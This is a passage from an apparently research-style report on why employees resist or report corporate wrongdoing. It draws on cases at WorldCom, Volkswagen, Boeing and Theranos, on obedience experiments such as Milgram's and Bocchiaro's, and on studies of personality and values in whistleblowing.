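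Haugen fits less well. She worked on misinformation and espionage, but many of her best-known disclosures were about children. Facebook used this against her, complaining that she had testified more than six times "to not working on the subject matter in question" (ABC News, 2021). The complaint has some merit, but she was relying on the company's own research rather than her personal observations, and she had access to that research without being responsible for the subject.

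Being responsible for checking doesn't make someone resist, either. Schmidt held Johnson's post before him, and US prosecutors later charged Schmidt over what he told regulators in August 2015, the same month Johnson told them the truth. Schmidt's lawyer said the case rested on a misunderstanding of those conversations. Both men had been on the same misleading call ten months earlier, so neither access nor job title easily explains why they acted differently.

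Cooper's auditors had also missed a chance to expose the fraud six months before they pursued the entries. In December 2001 they received a chart listing $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate", close to what the whole telecommunications network had spent. Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what it was for. Someone then cut the figure to $204 million, and the final audit report explained the missing money in a footnote. The investigators accept that the auditors let the matter go partly because the audit was mainly about operations, but one employee said the department also didn't want to seem to be digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

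Ewbank had a similar history. In his complaint, later published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he recalls searching Boeing's records after European regulators asked about incidents involving a confusing cockpit alert. He found five more possible cases, but his managers decided not to tell the regulators. He admits that he didn't recognise at the time how significant many such events were. Someone studying Boeing in 2014, Volkswagen in late 2014 or WorldCom in 2001 might have counted Ewbank, Johnson or Cooper, respectively, among the employees who complied.

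Something usually changed before they acted. Ewbank complained after a second crash, and Johnson spoke after regulators had been pressing Volkswagen for months. At WorldCom, the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April 2002, and the accounting firm KPMG had just replaced Arthur Andersen as auditor. Beresford and colleagues heard conflicting explanations for why Cooper brought the audit forward. They think a letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission may have contributed, as may her suspicion after Sullivan screamed at her about a different audit. By then she had a better chance of being heard than in December, though her character presumably hadn't changed.

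Most of these resisters had colleagues who agreed with them. Zhang said that "everyone agreed that the situation was terrible", but they disagreed about whether to spend time on it. Pierson heard the same worries from many staff at Renton. Ewbank's co-workers told him that they saw the problems but feared for their jobs, and two veteran engineers, Rick Ludtke and Carlo Ruelos, had backed synthetic airspeed alongside him. However, Ray Craig, a former chief pilot on the MAX, remembered synthetic airspeed as less ready than its supporters believed and defended Boeing's attention to safety. Still, many peers had evidently recognised a problem and stopped at a later phase of the decision, when they judged that objecting would be useless or too risky.

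At Volkswagen, some colleagues did more than stay silent. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Employees Say Manager Told Them to Destroy 'Defeat Device' Evidence* (2016) reports that just before the scandal broke, a supervisor hinted to staff that they should remove evidence. A spokesperson for German prosecutors said that "everyone understood" the hint. At WorldCom, two managers whom Cooper's team questioned about prepaid capacity knew much more than they told the auditors.

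Shultz, Cheung and their laboratory director had left Theranos before they spoke to the press. Pierson and Zhang also no longer had jobs to lose when their accounts became public, and Haugen testified after resigning. Johnson and Cooper were still employed when they made their decisive disclosures, as was Ewbank when he filed his complaint. Jubb's strict definition of whistleblowing would exclude Cooper because she was doing her job and took her findings to her own company's board, though she is one of the best-known whistleblowers in American business.

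### The objectors who failed

We know about all these people because someone eventually noticed them. Suppose that 100 senior and 100 junior employees object to frauds, and that ten of the senior objections lead to public exposure but only two of the junior ones do. Newspapers would then feature five times as many senior resisters, even though both groups objected equally often. A sample of famous cases therefore reflects both what makes people object and what makes an objection succeed, and it is hard to separate the two.

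Good evidence is the trait most open to this suspicion. An employee with thousands of documents or a ledger full of unexplained entries is far more likely to convince a journalist or a board than one who correctly but vaguely senses that something is wrong. Famous resisters would therefore tend to have seen the evidence directly, even if people without it objected just as often. Objections that worked quietly are also missing from the known cases, because if a manager listens and cancels the false entry, there is no scandal to study.

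Official inquiries uncover some of the resisters who are missing from better-known accounts. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* includes documents from Pierson, Ewbank and at least five much less well-known people, including Martin Bickeboeller and Michael Dostert. The Volkswagen engineers of 2006 came to light only because prosecutors investigated the company years later, and they remain anonymous.

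WorldCom provides the best evidence about people whose objections failed, because Beresford and colleagues could interview many employees and search millions of pages of records. They couldn't question Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, so their account of who ordered what is incomplete. Even so, they identified several managers who had refused improper entries long before Cooper's audit. Most of these refusals concerned accruals (money set aside for expected bills), which executives were releasing without justification to make costs look lower.

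David Schneeman, acting finance chief of a WorldCom subsidiary, refused in 2000 to release $50 million of accruals without an explanation. Myers threatened to fly to Washington and book the entry himself. Dolores DiCicco, vice-president of finance for the wireless division, repeatedly refused to cut her reported costs by $150 million, even when Sullivan asked her in person. She also told her staff not to accept orders to do it. In both cases, someone in the head office's General Accounting group made the entry instead.

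Steven Brabbs, a finance director in Britain, was more persistent. In April 2000 he found that head office had cut his division's recorded costs by $33.6 million, and nobody would give him a satisfactory reason. He refused to put the adjustment in the British company's official accounts. When Ebbers and Sullivan visited in May, he flagged it in a footnote on his first slide. Ebbers asked what the note meant, Sullivan said the adjustment came from a review of the accruals, and Ebbers said nothing more. Brabbs also told Andersen's British auditors, and in October he was still asking head office to justify or reverse the entry.

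Like Cooper, Brabbs took his concern to the outside auditor. Andersen's American team apparently accepted management's explanation, whereas KPMG's partner encouraged Cooper to continue and later told Sullivan that the accounting was wrong. The cases also differed in other ways. Brabbs had one entry, which he thought might have a legitimate explanation, and he didn't take it to the board's audit committee, while Cooper had billions of dollars of entries and an admission from the controller. But the auditors' responses clearly mattered, and a comparison of Brabbs's and Cooper's personalities would miss that.

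One manager's refusal could also shift the fraud to another method. At the end of 2000, Charles Wasserott, who managed accounting for domestic network costs, refused to release another $60 million to $70 million in accruals because his group had no surplus left. Two more senior executives agreed with him but didn't ask whether the demands were improper. Myers and his deputy stopped asking Wasserott's group for releases, and the following quarter the company began booking running costs as assets. The available accruals had nearly run out by then, so his resistance was only part of the reason for the switch.

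These objectors make the link between responsibility and resistance more convincing because they weren't chosen for being famous. Schneeman, DiCicco, Brabbs and Wasserott all objected to entries affecting accounts they were responsible for. Many staff in General Accounting, even qualified accountants, said they saw their job as simply entering numbers. The manager who booked DiCicco's $150 million said the request hadn't worried him, because he often received large ones like it.

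Responsibility also limited what people challenged. Wasserott's group held back surplus accruals to smooth its own results, which accounting rules didn't allow, and Wasserott suggested a policy change that freed more money for release. When Myers took $75 million from an account set aside for a federal telecommunications charge, the size of the release concerned the group, but it didn't control that account and didn't question him.

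## In experiments, how many people refuse a wrong order, and what makes refusal more likely?

Nobody knows how many of WorldCom's accountants would have refused the entries that David Schneeman and Dolores DiCicco refused, because each employee got a different request at a different time, with different things to lose. In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same improper order, count how many refuse, and see how the count changes when they alter one detail, such as whether somebody else refuses first. The drawback is that the order comes from a stranger, and the participants go home within an hour or so.

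### A message to friends

The experiment that comes closest to whistleblowing took place at VU University in Amsterdam, where the psychologist Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues tested 149 students. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said he was studying sensory deprivation, in which people can't see or hear anything for a time. He said that in an earlier run in Rome, all six participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two of them asked him to stop. He now wanted to repeat the experiment on students, and he needed the participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading the friends they had named to sign up, without mentioning the dangers. He also hinted at paid work writing more of these messages.

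The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes to think, then led them to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was supposedly still deciding whether to approve the study. Students who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox anonymously. He went away for another seven minutes, so nobody had to defy him to his face. Students also knew they could withdraw without penalty.

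Even so, 114 of them (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the experimenter to the committee. Nine of those 14 had written the message before reporting him, so only five students, about 3%, both refused and reported. A personality questionnaire didn't distinguish the groups.

The 21 who refused without reporting had mostly made up their minds in the first room. The experimenter noticed that they then avoided conversation and eye contact, and Bocchiaro's team suspect they didn't realize they could do anything more. They resemble Ravi at the helmet company, who felt responsible but couldn't think whom to tell. Students who complied tended to say afterwards that the experimenter expected it of them, while those who defied him talked about being responsible for the harm. Some of these explanations may be excuses made afterwards.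 But *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (2026) also links refusal of harmful orders to how responsible people feel, though only in an exploratory analysis.

### What people expect of themselves

Bocchiaro's team described the same situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would comply, 31.9% said they would refuse, and 64.5% said they would report the experimenter. More of them, 18.8%, thought the average student at their university would comply.

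People seem to overestimate their willingness to defy a wrong order, whatever their temperament. Ohio State University's *Why resisting social pressure is harder than you think* (2025) describes research in which most people, rebellious or not, rated themselves above average at defying immoral or illegal orders, and they can't all be right. People also underestimated obedience in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which participants were told to give electric shocks to a stranger. According to the Open University, members of the public predicted that participants would stop at about 140 volts, but the average participant stopped at 368.

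Vanity probably isn't the only reason people overestimate how likely they are to refuse. A written description draws attention to the moral problem and removes the pressure of an experimenter waiting for an answer. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) repeated the sensory deprivation task with 600 students in Palermo. Of those who only read about it, 86% said they would refuse, but only 21% of those who faced the experimenter alone did so. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge that the question "What would you do?" may itself have hinted that something was wrong. An employee whose manager asks them to change a number doesn't get that hint.

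The person making the request can misjudge the situation too. Vanessa Bohns and her team asked students to persuade three strangers to write in a library book in pen, and to predict how many people they would have to approach. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Social Pressures Tip Our Ethical Balancing Acts?* reports that people making such requests underestimated the pressure they were putting on others. A manager may therefore believe that staff felt free to say no. Employees' predictions of their own behavior, in a survey or a job interview, are also weak evidence of how they will act.

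### When Milgram's participants stopped

Milgram (1963) told his participants that they were helping with a study of punishment and memory. Each participant played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" a stronger shock for each wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him to continue.

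In the first and most famous version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, but he ran many other versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end, so most people refused at some point. That average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so the differences between versions are more informative.

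| Version | Participants | Stopped short of 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner audible from the next room | 40 | 15 (38%) |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 40 | 31 (78%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 20 | 16 (80%) |
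| Two fellow teachers refuse | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 40 | 39 (98%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 40 | 3 (8%) |

In all eight of the Milgram experiments that Packer (2008) analysed in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be let out. Versions with more refusals at 150 volts also had more refusals overall, which wasn't true of any other voltage. The learner's growing expressions of pain made no such difference. Packer suggests that those who refused thought the learner's right to leave outweighed the experimenter's orders. The first version partly fits this explanation, since the learner never cried out and all 14 people who refused had already given 300 volts, according to a table published by Macmillan.

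Another version of the experiment casts some doubt on the explanation based on rights. In it, the learner said at the outset that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. Of 40 participants, 24 stopped early, compared with 15 in the standard version, but Haslam and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect after accounting for the other differences between versions. It seems safer to say that a clear event, such as a direct request to stop, gives people a reason to reconsider that a gradual worsening doesn't.

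Burger (2009) notes in *Replicating Milgram* that 79% of Milgram's participants who went beyond 150 volts continued to the end. He therefore stopped at 150 volts when he ran a milder version with 70 adults in 2006, and found compliance only slightly lower than Milgram had. The 79% figure doesn't prove that passing 150 volts made people more obedient, because the least obedient participants had already left.

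The sociologist Matthew Hollander studied recordings of more than 100 of the sessions and identified six forms of resistance, from silence and sighing to telling the experimenter that they wouldn't go on. In Barncard (2015), *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*, Hollander says that participants who eventually stopped resisted sooner and in more varied ways. Of those who stopped, 98% said something like "I can't do this anymore", compared with fewer than 20% of those who went to the end. The 98% is unsurprising, since people usually stop by saying so, but the lower figure means that some people said they were stopping and then let the experimenter talk them out of it.

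The people who complied didn't follow instructions very faithfully either. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings against the official procedure, which required the teacher to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4% of these sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who later refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs. The gap may be partly because they left before the worst of the screaming, when everybody broke the rules more often. Still, the obedient participants kept giving shocks while ruining the memory test. Theranos staff did something similar when they deleted failed data points so that patient testing could continue.

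It is also unclear how many participants believed they were hurting anyone. Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions, and the British Psychological Society reports that most participants were sceptical that anyone had come to serious harm. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) covers later archival work, which found that people who fully believed in the shocks tended to stop sooner. If so, Milgram's figures overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. However, people who have just given 450 volts have a strong motive to say they never believed the shocks were real. Employees can also be unsure whether they are causing harm. Cheung spent weeks wondering whether she was missing something about the Theranos machines.

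### Why most people refused to insult a stranger

Most participants refused in a study that preceded the Amsterdam one. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) had participants test another person, who was secretly working with the researchers, and deliver one of 15 increasingly hostile comments after each failure. Only 30% delivered all 15, whereas more than 80% of the Amsterdam participants wrote the message.

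The researchers had deliberately made refusal easier by keeping the victim close by and the authority remote. In Milgram's experiments, refusals rose from 15 of 40 to 24 when he put the learner in the same room, and to 31 in another version when the experimenter left. By contrast, the students in Amsterdam couldn't see anybody suffering. The victims were their friends or acquaintances, which should have made refusal more likely, since 17 of the 20 people whom Milgram told to shock a friend or relative stopped early. But these friends weren't there, the harm lay in the future, and a committee might still forbid the study. A student could easily assume, as Joan did at the helmet company, that preventing the harm was somebody else's job.

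The two studies also count refusal differently. People ordered to deliver 15 insults, each slightly worse than the last, had 15 chances to refuse, and refusing any one counted as disobedience, while the Amsterdam students had only one request to refuse. The difference between 30% and more than 80% therefore shouldn't be attributed to distance alone.

A second demand can make people more likely to refuse if it is unpleasant enough. In one version in Palermo, the experimenter said that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings with the recruits. Refusals rose from 21% to 59%. One participant admitted thinking the research was valuable and refusing only to avoid the meetings, so the extra refusals may owe more to irritation than to conscience, though they still count as refusals.

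Students were also more likely to refuse if they had just refused someone else. In another version, before the main task, a professor asked students to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him. Nearly all declined, and 42% of those who declined also refused to write the message. The researchers left out five students who agreed to lie for the professor, but even if all five had written the message, the figure would have been about 40%.

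### One ally or two

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of people working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. The University of Kansas' *Conformity and Obedience* says that participants went along with the group on a third of these trials, and that 76% did so at least once. When Asch gave some participants a partner who answered correctly, those participants gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often, although the rest of the group still disagreed with both of them.

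Allies increased refusals even more. When two fellow teachers refused to continue in Milgram's laboratory, only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 25 in the standard version. Among the students in Palermo, refusals rose from 21% to 76% when two confederates sat beside the participant and declined to write. One offered to give her money back and called the experimenter's behaviour wrong, and the other told him his research was unethical.

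The rebels' presence in the room mattered. In another version, the experimenter only mentioned that some students, including the previous one, had refused, and a note on the screen repeated this. Refusals reached 26%, which isn't reliably different from 21%. Nobody appeared to have suffered for refusing, so fear of punishment can't explain why the news had so little effect. Hearing about a former colleague who refused may therefore encourage an employee much less than working beside someone who refuses.

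But one rebel may not be enough. Burger included a version in which a confederate refused to go on, and to his surprise participants obeyed about as often as those who had seen nobody refuse. This may be because his sessions ended at 150 volts, which left less time for the example to take effect, or because he used only one rebel, while Milgram and the Palermo researchers used two. When two out of three people refuse, a participant who wants to fit in should refuse too. Some of the Palermo students said they had done this, and one who had wanted to write the message explained, "I was much affected by them". *On the dynamics of disobedience* leaves open how much of this apparently moral behaviour is ordinary conformity to a new majority.

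This makes Asch's partner version the better guide to most workplaces, even though its task was trivial and nobody gave orders. The participant and partner were still outnumbered, as Cheung and Shultz were when they confided in each other at Theranos. It is much easier for a resister to find one colleague who agrees than to find enough to outnumber those who are going along.

### Colleagues who have already gone along

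The obvious people to approach are those who know about the wrongdoing, but some will already have taken part. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) studied what such people think of someone who refuses. In one task, detailed in Reinhart's *Resenting moral rebels* (2017), participants had to pick the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. Participants then saw a form, supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose because the exercise was offensive.

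People who had themselves accused the Black suspect disliked the refuser. According to *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), uninvolved observers preferred the refuser to someone who had complied. The refuser had done nothing to the participants, but they assumed such a person would look down on them. In a further study, the dislike disappeared when participants had first written about a quality or value important to them, presumably because they then felt less need to defend themselves.

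The evidence that people dislike moral rebels is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a replication database, lists two attempts to repeat the work, both of which failed. One repeated the study about values with 75 people online, split into three groups of 20 to 28, which were small enough to miss a modest effect. Two later experiments did find the dislike again. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that research within organisations conflicts on how people receive a moral objector, and some of it suggests that objecting can win approval by reaffirming values the group shares. It seems reasonable to expect resentment from some complicit colleagues, but not necessarily from all.

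If the effect is real, timing may explain why a refuser can attract some people and annoy others. The rebels in Palermo spoke up before the participant had written anything, so the participant could join them without losing self-respect. Monin's refuser appeared after the participants had made their accusation, when agreeing with him meant admitting that they had done something wrong. If so, an objector at work would do best to speak before colleagues have signed anything. But good evidence often takes months to gather, and many colleagues will have signed by then.

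Fear of such dislike may be what keeps people obedient. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) discuss the idea that people follow harmful orders partly because openly defying an authority breaks a social norm, and they expect their peers to think badly of them for it. Two rebels in the room remove that fear, and may even make the participant fear being disliked for complying, since the rebels have just called it unethical.

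### An hour with a stranger and a year in a company

These experiments have a big advantage over real cases because the researchers decided who would have an ally. In Palermo they assigned students to the versions at random, so the jump from 21% to 76% can't have come from braver students choosing braver friends. We can't rule out that kind of explanation at Theranos, where Cheung and Shultz may have become close partly because both tended to worry about bad data.

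The percentages apply less well to workplaces. Only 9.4% of the Amsterdam students reported the experimenter, whereas 47% of US federal employees who saw wrongdoing told somebody who could act on it. The students reported less often even though they risked no salary and could post the form anonymously. One reason may be that they had only ten minutes to consider a peculiar request from a man they had just met, while an employee can go home, think about it, check the figures and ask a friend. The federal figure is also self-reported, so it is probably somewhat too high.

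Employees also have time to change their minds, as Stuart Johnson did at Volkswagen, in ways that an hour-long experiment can't capture. But after months of complying, they have more to defend, because they may have accepted a promotion or reassured a customer. Laboratory participants have little of this to defend, and they don't depend on the experimenter for their mortgage payments or a reference.

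In one respect, the standard experiments probably overstate how often people would refuse at work. Companies divide harmful tasks among many people, so few employees directly inflict the harm themselves. In Milgram's closest version, the participant read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. The staff in WorldCom's General Accounting group who thought of their job as entering numbers were in a similar position. They would also never meet the investors they harmed, whereas a nurse or a factory safety inspector may know the people at risk.

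Experiments that count a single refusal are also weak evidence of whether people would keep refusing. A brain-imaging experiment, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, provides better evidence because it gave people repeated orders to shock someone. Its participants included 53 military officer cadets, who are at least used to a real chain of command. All of them refused at least once. Between 62% and 66% refused on a tenth or more of the trials, slightly fewer than the 71% to 75% of civilians in earlier work. Only six cadets refused on more than 90% of trials.

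## Do personality and values predict who refuses?

People in the same situation behaved differently however the researchers arranged their experiments. Among the Palermo students, 21% refused without help from anyone, while 24% wrote the message even after two others beside them had refused. Perhaps temperament or values make some people more inclined to resist, which is mostly how Cheung and Shultz explained their own behaviour.

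### The case for a disposition to resist

A moral rebel, as psychologists use the term, is someone who refuses to go along when doing so would betray their values. Tammy Sonnentag, Mark Barnett and Taylor Wadian have treated moral rebelliousness as a lasting tendency that a questionnaire can measure. In their account, moral rebels have high self-esteem, a low need to belong and a strong moral identity, meaning that being a moral person is central to how they see themselves.

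Sanderson (2020), in *Why Do Some Stand, and Others Sit, When Facing a Moral Challenge*, similarly describes moral rebels as people who are confident in their own judgment, hard to embarrass and much less concerned than others about fitting in, and who tend to think their views are better than other people's. She names Cheung and Shultz as examples. Shultz fits this description rather well, but Cheung doesn't, at least at first, because she thought for weeks that she must be missing something.

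Some of Sanderson's evidence is only distantly related to corporate fraud. For example, teenagers who used calm reasoning in arguments with their mothers, rather than whining or insults, were later better at resisting pressure from friends to drink or take drugs. She concludes that anyone can learn to be a moral rebel. If she's right, the tendency is partly a skill, and a questionnaire would measure how much practice someone has had as well as what they are like.

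There is some evidence that such questionnaires predict behaviour. Wadian and Sonnentag (2022), in *Predicting Rebellion to Morally Compromising Situations*, report that scores on a new measure of the tendency predicted whether participants actually refused to go along with something morally wrong. But their conference abstract gives no figure for the strength of the link, which may be too weak to be of much use.

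People who have won prizes for moral courage do seem to differ from others in personality and values. *Personality Characteristics of Morally Courageous Individuals* (Baumert, Sckopke and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 recipients of such awards in Germany and Austria, and 48 people who nominated themselves, with 323 demographically similar people who said they had never acted with moral courage. The courageous groups were more extraverted, more easily angered and more likely to notice the moral side of everyday events. They attached less importance to loyalty and authority, and were less socially anxious and less inclined to avoid risks.

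However, the researchers measured these people after they had acted, and a public award could easily make someone more sociable and less worried about what others think. Also, some members of the comparison group may never have witnessed anything that called for courage, so they aren't equivalent to the technicians who ran the same failed controls as Cheung.

In *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (2023), Baumert, Mentrup and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring personality first. They gave questionnaires to 1,108 people in Germany, who then reported every day for a week on any wrongdoing they had witnessed. Of these, 678 described 1,965 incidents and said they had intervened in 33% of them, usually by speaking to the person responsible.

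Self-efficacy, a person's general belief that they can deal with problems, was the trait that best predicted intervention. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 5 multiplied the odds of intervening by 1.69, which would raise a 33% chance to about 45%. People prone to moral disengagement, the habit of making excuses for breaking their own standards, were less likely to intervene. Moral attentiveness and risk avoidance, which set the award winners apart, made no reliable difference in this study. Most of the incidents were fairly mundane and involved only strangers, so intervening may not have required much tolerance of risk.

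How people saw the particular incident mattered much more than their general traits. When someone felt one point more responsible than usual, or one point more able to make a difference, their odds of intervening rose more than fourfold. Some of this may be hindsight, because a person who has just told off a queue-jumper will probably remember having felt responsible. Still, only about 30% of the variation in intervening was between people. The rest was between incidents the same person witnessed, which no measure of stable personality could have predicted.

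Workplace studies have found links of similar strength. Fischer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.25 between whistleblowing and proactive personality, the tendency to change one's surroundings rather than be constrained by them. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, about 6% in this case. In a survey of roughly 500 Norwegian municipal employees, extraversion correlated at 0.26 with having blown the whistle.

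These results don't support the idea that people who object are malcontents. In *Individual differences in social control*, Moisuc, Brauer and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who confront wrongdoers are "bitter complainers" or "well-adjusted leaders", using four studies with 1,003 participants. Baumert and colleagues (2023) list this work among several studies in which extraverted and open-minded people were more willing to intervene, which fits leaders better than complainers. Participants were mostly responding to hypothetical scenarios, though, and outgoing people may just find it easier to imagine themselves speaking up.

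### Direct tests of six broad traits

To measure personality broadly, researchers often use the HEXACO model, which has six traits. Honesty-humility means being fair and sincere even when one could get away with exploiting people. Emotionality covers fearfulness and sentimentality, and agreeableness covers patience and forgiveness. The other three are extraversion, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility seems the most likely trait to predict resistance, since fair-minded people should judge a dubious practice more harshly.

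Bocchiaro's team used the HEXACO questionnaire in the Amsterdam experiment and found no significant differences between the groups on any of its six traits. However, only 14 students reported the experimenter, compared with 114 who obeyed, so the result doesn't rule out a role for personality. With so few reporters, the two groups' average scores had to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The reporters scored 0.51 standard deviations lower on emotionality and 0.47 higher on openness, both just below that threshold.

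Fischer and colleagues convert these differences into correlations of −0.25 and 0.23, which they class as medium-sized. Those figures assume equal numbers of reporters and obedient students. With the actual 14 reporters and 114 obedient students, the correlations are roughly −0.16 and 0.15. The experiment is therefore compatible with personality having a modest effect or none.

In a much larger study, *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) measured the personalities of 724 people online. A week later, they asked them to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and discharging patients very early, and to say whether they would tell someone who could do something about it. The six traits together explained only 3% of the variation in people's answers. Honesty-humility had no reliable effect on the choice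 to report. More emotional people were slightly more likely to say they would report, the opposite of the Amsterdam result, but Fischer and Gollwitzer treat this as only suggestive.

Real cases gave a different result. In *Personality and Whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2023), German employees completed the same questionnaire and then recalled the most serious wrongdoing they had seen at work. Of the 596 who answered, 199 had seen wrongdoing, and about half of those had reported it to someone who could act. The six traits explained about 15% of the variation in reporting. On a five-point scale, each extra point of honesty-humility went with nearly double the odds of having reported, and each extra point of conscientiousness with 2.64 times the odds.

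Fischer also compared these two studies with the Amsterdam experiment and with a game in which 88 students could report wrongdoing at a cost to themselves. The last four columns show by how many standard deviations the people who reported outscored those who didn't.

| Method | People | Reported | Honesty-humility | Emotionality | Conscientiousness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined hospital | 724 | 88% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
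| Recalled real case | 199 | 49% | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Amsterdam experiment, without the 21 who only refused | 128 | 11% | 0.03 | −0.51 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Game with real costs | 88 | 38% | 0.64 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The effects of conscientiousness and openness are at least consistent in direction. Honesty-humility ranges from no effect to a large one, and the effect of emotionality changes direction. Even conscientiousness isn't a reliable predictor, because it had almost no connection with whistleblowing among the Norwegian municipal employees, although they answered a different questionnaire.

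The same six traits explained 15% of the variation in one study and 3% in the other. Fischer suggests the results differ because hypothetical scenarios leave out most of the decision. Someone reading about the hospital learns immediately that something may be wrong and that reporting is an option. In a real workplace, personality could affect whether a person notices the problem, feels responsible for it and thinks of anyone to tell, and small effects at each step could add up. Pat, who assumed that somebody had retested the helmets, might well have ticked "report" if a researcher had described the situation to him.

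Part of the gap is probably due to chance. In a small sample, any six measurements will appear to explain something, even if meaningless. With about 190 people, the expected figure from chance alone is roughly 4%, and with 724 it is about 1.5%. Nearly everyone in the hospital study also said they would report, so there were few differences in their answers for the traits to predict.

A more serious weakness of the recall study is that employees described their personalities after they had reported or kept quiet, in some cases perhaps years later. A nurse who once reported a dangerous colleague has good reason to agree that she is honest and diligent, while one who said nothing may have become more modest about her principles. Fischer accepts that reporting, or the retaliation that followed, may have changed people's personalities, rather than their personalities leading them to report. The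 hospital study doesn't have this problem, but its participants had no job to lose. The figure for real decisions could plausibly lie between 3% and 15%.

Personality may also affect who sees wrongdoing. Near and Miceli wrote in 1996 that whistleblowers are basically employees who are "in the wrong place at the wrong time". But in the recall study, one extra point of agreeableness roughly halved the odds of having seen any wrongdoing, and one extra point of openness roughly doubled them. Agreeable people may choose more pleasant employers, or they may interpret the same conduct more kindly. In the second case, studies that compare only people who saw wrongdoing will miss some of the influence of personality.

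### Concern for outsiders and loyalty to colleagues

Values and fearfulness may affect different parts of the decision to refuse. *Self-Regulatory Processes in the Appraisal of Moral Courage Situations* reports a study in which people from Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands judged six situations calling for moral courage. Those who put more weight on the welfare of others were more likely to see that somebody had broken a norm. A tendency to freeze or hesitate under stress affected how risky people thought it would be to intervene. By that account, Pat might have needed different values, while Tomas, who feared for his family's income, might have needed stronger nerves or more savings.

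Dungan and colleagues used the 2010 survey of US federal employees to test values against many other explanations. They combined answers to dozens of questions into 14 factors, then used all 14 together to predict whether employees who had seen wrongdoing had reported it or told no one. Two of the factors, concern for others and loyalty, measured moral values. Concern for others included items such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Loyalty covered how much people would worry about getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation or seeming disloyal.

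Of the employees the researchers compared, 57% had reported. The table shows, for some of the factors, how a one-point rise in that factor alone would change that rate if the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Odds ratio per point | Reporting rate, starting from 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32 | 64% |
| Understanding what the official reporting bodies do | 1.16 | 61% |
| Seeing the organisation as fair | 1.13 | 60% |
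| Having been taught how to report and what one's rights are | 1.00 | 57% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |

Concern for others had the largest effect, but not by a wide margin. Its odds ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.20, while the odds ratio for understanding the reporting bodies could be as high as 1.26. The factors were also measured on different scales. An employee at the top of the scale for concern for others would have roughly three times the odds of reporting as one at the bottom. The same comparison for either understanding the reporting bodies or seeing the organisation as fair gives odds about 1.6 times as high. However, few employees differ by the full length of a scale.

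The link with loyalty is less certain. It was only just statistically significant, and it became marginal when the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. The effect of concern for others remained significant after the same adjustment.

These employees were also describing themselves up to a year after the event, and they knew the survey was about whistleblowing. On one item in the concern scale, they rated how strongly they agreed that they would risk ridicule to stand up for other people's rights. Someone who has reported her boss can hardly disagree with that, and someone who kept quiet may find it awkward to agree. The organisational factors have a similar problem, because an employee who reports a fraud to the inspector general will learn what the inspector general does.

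To deal with this, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about all 14 factors before mentioning whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty then predicted whether people said they would report wrongdoing. This shows that people aren't just justifying what they have already done, but it doesn't show that values lead them to act, because this second study measured only intentions.

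The same workers were poor judges of what would predict their answers. When asked how important each of 14 factors would be in someone's decision to blow the whistle, they ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. They ranked protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and the fairness of the organisation highest.

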